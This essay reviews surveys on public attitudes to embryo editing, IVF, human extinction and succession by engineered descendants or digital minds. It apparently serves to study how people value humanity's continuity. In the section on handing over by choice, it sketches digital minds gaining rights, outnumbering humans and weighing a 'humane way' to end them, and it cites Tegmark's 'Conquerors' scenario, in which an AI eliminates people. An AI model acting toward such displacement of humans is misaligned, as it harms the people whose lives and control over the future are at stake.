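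In the same year, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding declaration on the human genome. It describes the genome as underlying "the fundamental unity of all members of the human family" and, in a symbolic sense, as the heritage of humanity. Few of Pew's respondents expressed this concern for humanity as a whole. Diplomats and bioethicists may have thought about the question longer than the public has, or they may consider it more important.

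The one known breach came in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to make children resistant to HIV. Three children were born as a result, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. In May 2025, three international and American organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Later that year, American start-ups including Manhattan Genomics and Preventive announced plans to develop embryo editing, which they said would prevent inherited disease. The public accepts that purpose most readily, but laws forbid embryo editing more often than other methods.

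Embryo screening faces fewer legal barriers. Singapore does not permit screening for traits that depend on many genes, but *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* notes that doctors have used it in China and that a few companies sell it in the United States. Many of these companies limit it to medical traits, but in 2025 Nucleus Genomics began offering American parents predictions of their embryos' height and intelligence. Most people in the survey by Furrer and colleagues did not think parents should use such predictions to choose an embryo.

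Stated interest in embryo screening is a poor guide to how many parents will pay for it. Among Furrer and colleagues' participants, 82% would be at least slightly interested in screening if they were already undergoing IVF, but only 30% would probably or definitely consider IVF to get it. Half of those who were interested would pay no more than $1,000 for screening, even if someone else paid for the IVF. Orchid, a screening company, has charged about $2,500 per embryo. Only about one in forty American babies is conceived through IVF, so screening could not change the population much at present even if every IVF patient used it. Cheaper and easier IVF would remove that limit.

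### The precedent of IVF

Supporters of enhancement often point out that the public once opposed IVF too. Meyer and colleagues cite a 1969 Harris poll in which most Americans objected to it, and the American Medical Association called for a moratorium on research. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. A month later, over 60% of Americans supported IVF and said they would consider using it. In Meyer and colleagues' survey, 78% had no moral objection to IVF and 6% called it wrong. The number of American babies born through assisted reproduction more than tripled between 1996 and 2017.

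Many people had feared that IVF would produce damaged children, and perhaps the birth of a healthy baby showed them they were mistaken. Opinion had changed within a month of her birth, too soon for most people to have grown used to IVF. Someone who had objected in 1969 because of the danger to children could have changed their mind on this evidence without giving up any principle.

But one healthy baby was not much evidence of safety, and no medical result could settle the objection of someone who believed that conception should not take place in a laboratory. If people with that belief later stopped objecting, it may have been because IVF had become familiar and their friends had children by it. The experiment in which people became more willing to use a service after hearing that most others used it shows how this could happen, though they may have taken its popularity as a sign that it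 worked.

The polls show that opinion changed but not why, so they fit both explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after, and ask those who had changed their minds why. Reasons they would have accepted earlier, such as years of healthy births, would suggest that they had learned something. If they could say only that everybody does it now, their standards had probably weakened.

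IVF is also a selective example, because people remember it for winning acceptance. Americans became less keen on brain chips between 2016 and 2021, and hardly more willing to accept editing for intelligence between 2014 and Pew's later survey. IVF had an advantage over both because it restores an ability most people have, by helping infertile couples have ordinary children. Its success is a good reason to expect people to accept new treatments for disease, but a weaker reason to expect them to accept children unlike any before them.

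But IVF also made embryo screening possible, and people who accept screening for disease may find it easier to accept screening for intelligence. A couple in 1978 who wanted only a healthy baby did not have to decide whether their grandchildren should choose among embryos by predicted height, and the grandchildren will make that decision when IVF is already ordinary medicine.

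## Surveys of attitudes to human extinction and replacement

Parents who screen or edit an embryo want there to be a next generation, so surveys about those choices can't show how much people would mind if there were none. A few psychologists have asked about this directly. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) report in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* that 78% of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad and 22% said it would not.

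When survey respondents call human extinction bad, it is hard to tell why. Some may be thinking of eight billion deaths, and others of the centuries of human life that would never happen. Only concern for what comes afterwards is a preference for continuity. Someone who wanted nobody to be killed, but didn't care whether anyone was born next century, would also call extinction bad.

### Parfit's three outcomes

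Derek Parfit devised a way to separate these concerns. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because it accounts for nearly all the deaths. He chose the difference between the two wars, because only the death of everyone would make recovery impossible.

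Schubert and colleagues put a version of this question to 1,251 British participants. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe, and the 99% with 80% so that recovery would be easier to believe. If someone thought the gap between 80% and 100% was bigger than the gap between no catastrophe and 80%, they counted that person as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Each participant read one of five versions:

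- **Control:** the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people.
- **Animals:** it kills 80% or 100% of zebras.
- **Sterilisation:** it kills nobody, but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- **Reminder:** the control version, with a note that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future after extinction.
- **Utopia:** if anyone survives, humanity goes on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness. If nobody does, all human knowledge and culture are lost.

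The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants who did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% |

These shares exclude participants who did not rank the three outcomes in the expected order, because the researchers did not ask them about the gaps between outcomes. The excluded participants made up 8% to 22% of each group, and would include anyone who thought it better for everybody to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world.

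Parfit was right about most people, but the three quarters of British participants in the control group who did not find extinction uniquely bad may still have valued humanity's future. Suppose someone judges a catastrophe by the number of deaths plus a fixed amount for the loss of the future. For this person, the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people is 80% of the deaths, and the difference between 80% and 100% is the remaining 20% plus the loss of the future. They will find extinction uniquely bad only if they think losing the future is worse than the deaths of 60% of the world's population, or about five billion people. Someone who thought it as bad as four billion deaths would give the same answer as someone who thought it didn't matter at all.

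This is clearer in the zebra version because few people grieve for individual zebras, so the end of the species doesn't have to matter much to outweigh the deaths. Many people therefore seem to value a species apart from its living members, but when the species is their own, the deaths matter more to them because the dead would include their families.

### What sterility and utopia add

The sterilisation version resembles Samuel Scheffler's story of worldwide infertility. If people cared only about killing, they would have little reason to think the last 20% made a special difference. In Britain, the share who found extinction uniquely bad was twice that in the control group. In the United States it was only ten percentage points higher, a difference just small enough that it might have been due to chance.

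More than half of the British participants, and 71% of the Americans, still thought the difference between no catastrophe and 80% sterilised was bigger than the difference between 80% and 100%. They may have been thinking of the billions of people who would never have the children they wanted. Some who gave the opposite answer may also have been thinking of living people, since the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to nurse them or grow their food. The sterilisation version therefore removes the deaths but not the harm to people already alive. A scenario in which everyone freely chose not to have children, and robots cared for the last generation, would come closer to measuring how much people value the species itself.

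In both countries, the share in the utopia group was 27 percentage points higher than in the reminder group. People in the reminder group were also told that humanity could have a long future, so the difference must have come from the promise of a happy one or the mention of lost knowledge and culture. That promise would have mattered little to someone who simply wanted the human line to continue. For perhaps a quarter of the participants, then, the value of humanity's future seems to depend on good lives or on culture. In the smaller American study, too, people who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse.

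The people in the utopia version never feel sad, which many bioconservatives would consider a serious loss. Francis Fukuyama, who doubts that people without jealousy could love, would presumably wonder whether people without sadness could miss anyone. The story nevertheless calls them "humanity", and most participants treated the loss of their world as worse than billions of deaths. Participants may have attributed the missing sadness to better circumstances rather than altered brains, since the story doesn't explain it.

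Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people, recruited through the effective altruism movement, who thought the most important cause was reducing threats to humanity's survival. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Of those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 95% in the utopia version. The corresponding figures for students at Oxford were 37% and 77%.

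People who did better on a short test of careful thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that more people might come to agree with Parfit if they thought about the question for longer. This is possible, but people who are good at puzzles may just be more willing to treat deaths as quantities to add and subtract.

### Reasons people give, and whether an heir could satisfy them

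More recently, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked two groups of Americans (185 and 251 people) and 143 people in China whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct within about a century.

| Answer | United States, 2022 | United States, 2024 | China, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 69% | 66% | 70% |
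| Neither good nor bad | 25% | 27% | 21% |
| Good | 6% | 7% | 9% |

The share who answered "bad" is about ten points lower than in the earlier American study, but that study offered no neutral answer. People may have chosen "neither" for different reasons. Some may care that nobody suffers but not whether anyone exists. Others may have been unsure, or thought that humanity does as much harm as good.

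A similar problem arose when Émile Torres invited philosophers to take a survey on extinction. One item was the statement that a world without humanity "would, all things considered, be good". A Daily Nous reader pointed out that this could mean either that such a world would contain more good than bad or that it would be better than a world with people. A forest full of contented animals might be good without being better than the same forest with people nearby.

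Coleman and colleagues gave one of the American groups a list of possible reasons and asked how strong each was. Participants gave the most weight to three reasons for thinking extinction bad: it would destroy all human progress, violate a duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to those who died.

A successor could satisfy the concern about progress if it understood what people had discovered and continued the work. Engineered descendants could do this, and so could some kinds of AI. But some people may mean that *humans* should make the progress, in which case progress by others would not satisfy them, even if it were faster.

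The duty to future generations is a reason to prefer posthuman descendants to machines as humanity's successors. People who made sure that their posthuman great-grandchildren lived well would have done their duty to a future generation. It would be odd to say the same of people who arranged for there to be no great-grandchildren and left a kind AI in charge. If the duty were instead owed to whoever exists later, including any AI that can suffer, it is hard to see how extinction without a successor could violate it, because there would be nobody to whom it was owed. People who oppose extinction for this reason probably think they have a duty to make sure that there are future generations, which is close to valuing lineage.

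Whether an extinction is painful doesn't depend on what replaces humanity. Humans could hand over peacefully to dull machines or be massacred by wise and joyful ones. Participants thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they thought both would be bad, so pain can't be their only objection.

Engineered descendants could therefore meet all three concerns, while an AI successor could meet the one about progress and, if the handover was gentle, the one about pain. But the participants weren't thinking about successors. Most assumed that extinction would involve a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. The wording in the 2024 study, "such that no human being will ever live anymore", would also cover a world full of flourishing posthumans if a respondent did not regard posthumans as human.

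### Why extinction ranks low among public priorities

In the 2022 American group, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. But when the 2024 group had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

The average doesn't show how much people disagreed about extinction. The standard deviation of its ranks, which measures their spread, was 2.7, higher than for any other issue. It would have been about 2.3 if people had chosen ranks at random, so many people must have put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

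People may value humanity's survival and still rank preventing extinction low because they think extinction is unlikely. The typical American in the 2022 group put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and said it would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority. The corresponding figures in China were 15% and 40%.

But probability does not seem to explain the ranking fully. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked some of their 1,000 participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be for preventing it to become the highest priority. This made the end of the world look larger by comparison, and the probability of extinction that people thought would justify making its prevention the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%. Yet they were no more willing than the control group to move resources from schools and hospitals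 to preventing extinction. Teaching people to weigh the size of a disaster by its probability didn't make them more willing either.

Coleman and colleagues suspect that many people prioritize those who are already alive and suffering. That would fit the earlier British and American experiments, in which people focused mainly on the victims of the catastrophe. It would also help explain why someone who sincerely wants humanity to go on forever can still vote for shorter hospital queues.

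### Support for banning new kinds of mind

None of these questions mentions a successor. The closest large survey is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run since 2021. One question is whether governments should ban sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of Americans with an opinion supported a ban in late 2024, up from 58% in 2021.

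In 2023, 63% of survey respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% supported a global ban on AI-enhanced humans and 72% a ban on robot-human hybrids, while 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers.

These figures are surprisingly similar. Someone who values lineage should object much less to an enhanced human than to a thinking machine, yet at least as many people would ban the enhanced human. One explanation is that most Americans value the present kind of human being and find anything else equally unwelcome. Another is that people tend to say yes when a pollster offers to ban something strange. The phrase "robot-human hybrid" suggests a film monster more than a person with a brain implant, and large majorities in Pew's polls accepted brain implants for treating paralysis.

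The answers on uploading are also less favourable than those from the 128 people who spent over an hour on a website about two uploaded characters. Those volunteers may already have been unusually interested in the subject, or encountering the fictional characters may have made them more favourable to uploading.

People can have good reasons to ban sentient AI other than keeping humanity's place. In 2023, 71% of AIMS respondents agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for it. Someone who thinks a machine could suffer, and expects companies to work it day and night, might support a ban to spare it that suffering.

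The 2024 survey also gives reason for caution about the other studies, because its results differed with how participants were recruited. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,099 Americans chosen to match the census closely and to 1,510 recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In the Prolific group, 57% supported a ban on sentient AI, nine percentage points fewer than in the other group, and the two groups differed on 82% of the questions. The Prolific group was more liberal and more familiar with AI, and 36% of it was non-religious, compared with 22% of the other group. Most of the gap remained after adjusting for such differences.

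Coleman and colleagues recruited their American participants through Prolific, and Schubert and colleagues did the same for their British experiment. Comparisons between groups who read different stories should be fairly reliable, because the same kind of people read each story. But the proportion of all Americans who think extinction would be bad could easily be several percentage points higher or lower than in the surveys.

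Religion could especially affect how people answer questions about extinction. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Torres argued that nearly all world religions rule out extinction as biologists understand it, because they hold that people have immortal souls or that God's plan for history can't be completed without people. One Christian reader added that people were made for eternal life and would remain human in it. Such a believer may find a question about a world without humans hard to answer because the idea seems contradictory to them.

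### Handing over by choice

A ban can prevent replacement only while people support it. In one scenario, they gradually stop supporting it because they like the machines. Some people want an artificial friend, a copy of a dead husband or a digital child. A friend who doesn't mind being switched off may seem fake, so companies supply minds that object to it. These minds then ask for wages, property and the vote. People who love some of them find it hard to refuse, and because software is easy to copy, the new citizens soon outnumber the human ones.

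If the digital minds could live well on a tiny fraction of the resources that a person needs, they might regard people as wasteful, even if they had human values and were not hostile. They could reason about us as people might reason about a small human group whose members each needed a trillion dollars to live decently. Other people would help the group up to a point, but might eventually look for a humane way to let it come to an end.

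Digital minds might also keep us. A society rich enough to settle other planets could support a few billion people at almost no cost. It might do so without asking whether the money could produce more happiness elsewhere, just as children pay for their grandparents' care. People and digital minds might instead live under separate governments, with people keeping the Earth.

The scenario's author guesses that most people today would find replacement by digital minds unsettling or abhorrent. That is probably right, but their opposition may not prevent replacement. People in the scenario vote on whether a particular kind of mind may own a house, keep its wages or refuse to be deleted, but never on replacement itself. Support for some legal rights for sentient AI was already at 38% in 2023. A poll could therefore find overwhelming opposition to replacement in every year of a process that ended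 in it. Similarly, in Nina Panickssery's account of slow change, each generation might approve of the next step without wanting the final result.

In an annual survey of effective altruists, about 22% of respondents agreed that most of the future's expected value "comes from digital minds' experiences", or those of other non-biological beings, and about 47% disagreed. Expected value is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Among respondents who considered AI risk a top priority, more agreed (37%) than disagreed (30%). The most committed members of the movement were almost evenly split.

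In another survey, effective altruists found extinction uniquely bad even without a prompt. The surveys covered different people in different years, but together they suggest that some of those who work hardest to prevent human extinction are not especially attached to the human species. Torres has accused them of this. However, the item on digital minds is a poor test of the accusation because it combines a forecast with a moral opinion. Someone who expects trillions of happy digital minds alongside a flourishing humanity should agree with it, while someone who would gladly give way to conscious machines should disagree if they think no machine will ever be conscious.

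### Why fear of AI does not measure the wish for continuity

Polls about the danger from AI are much more common than polls about succession. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random and finds that negative views of AI outnumber positive ones in all of them. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

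In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, and that more people were concerned about at least four other possible causes. Concern has very likely grown since then, but not necessarily by 27 points, because Quinnipiac asked only about a potential threat, which is easier to be concerned about than the end of the human race.

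Three quarters of Americans probably do want humanity to continue, but these polls can't show it. Anyone who doesn't want to be killed has a reason to worry about an AI that might kill everyone, even if they have no opinion about whether humans should still exist in the year 3000.

People with opposite hopes for humanity can also give the same answer. A bioconservative might be very concerned because machines could wipe out the species he loves. A transhumanist might be very concerned because she wants her grandchildren to survive long enough to become posthuman. Even a successionist could be very concerned, if he wanted a worthy successor and feared that careless companies would build an unconscious one.

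People who share a hope may also give different answers. A man who wants *Homo sapiens* to last unchanged for a million years will say he is not at all concerned if he believes chatbots are a passing fashion. Concern depends on both how likely people think a disaster is and how bad they think it would be, and a single question about concern can't separate the two.

### The missing experiment on how humanity gives way

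To measure the continuity preference, researchers would have to hold the danger constant and vary the manner of succession. No published study seems to have done this by comparing gradual with abrupt succession, descendants with machines, or endorsed with imposed change. Coleman and colleagues asked how bad extinction would be if it happened gradually or immediately, but their questions included no successors. Torres's opinion survey of philosophers and their students included the possibilities that a new human species might replace us and that extinction might be entirely voluntary, but it was not an experiment.

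The closest thing to a popular vote is an online questionnaire that the physicist Max Tegmark created to accompany his book *Life 3.0*. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asked readers what kind of future they wanted, and 14,866 people had answered when he wrote. They could choose among twelve scenarios, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises. In "Descendants", AIs replace people but allow them "a graceful exit", and people feel as proud as the parents of a clever child. In "Conquerors", an AI decides that people are a nuisance and gets rid of them by a method they don't understand.

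Nearly everyone would presumably prefer "Descendants", but it would be hard to know why, because people in that scenario approve of their successors, feel related to them and leave in peace, while in the other they do none of these things. The description of "Descendants" also tells readers that people would view the machines as worthy, which a critic of successionism would dispute, so the preference is partly built into the question.

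The respondents were also self-selected, and many presumably came to the questionnaire through the book. Roser left out all polls that anyone can sign up for, and gives an example of how they can go wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under thirty agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel.

A better experiment could use eight short stories in which nobody died early and which all ended with the same population of kind, intelligent and conscious beings. The stories would differ only in whether the successors were engineered descendants or machines, whether the change took ten years or a thousand, and whether the people affected approved it or a government imposed it on them. Each participant would read one story, then say how bad the outcome was and whether humanity had continued. A ninth group would read about a painless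 extinction with no successor, to show how much having a successor affected the answers.

If people cared mainly about lineage, they would rate every story about machines almost as badly as the one with no successor, no matter how slowly the change came or how many people had voted for it. If endorsement mattered most, they would accept machines that people had chosen more readily than descendants that a government had forced on them. People who wanted to keep the species as it is would dislike all eight stories.

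People can rate outcomes on a scale without giving anything up, so it would help to make them choose between two bad outcomes. Schubert and colleagues asked their participants from the effective altruism movement whether they would rather prevent a painless extinction or a catastrophe that killed half of humanity but allowed a full recovery. Researchers could replace the painless extinction with a painless handover to kind machines. Anyone who would let billions die to stop that handover must value something besides the people alive at the time, and their reasons would be worth recording.
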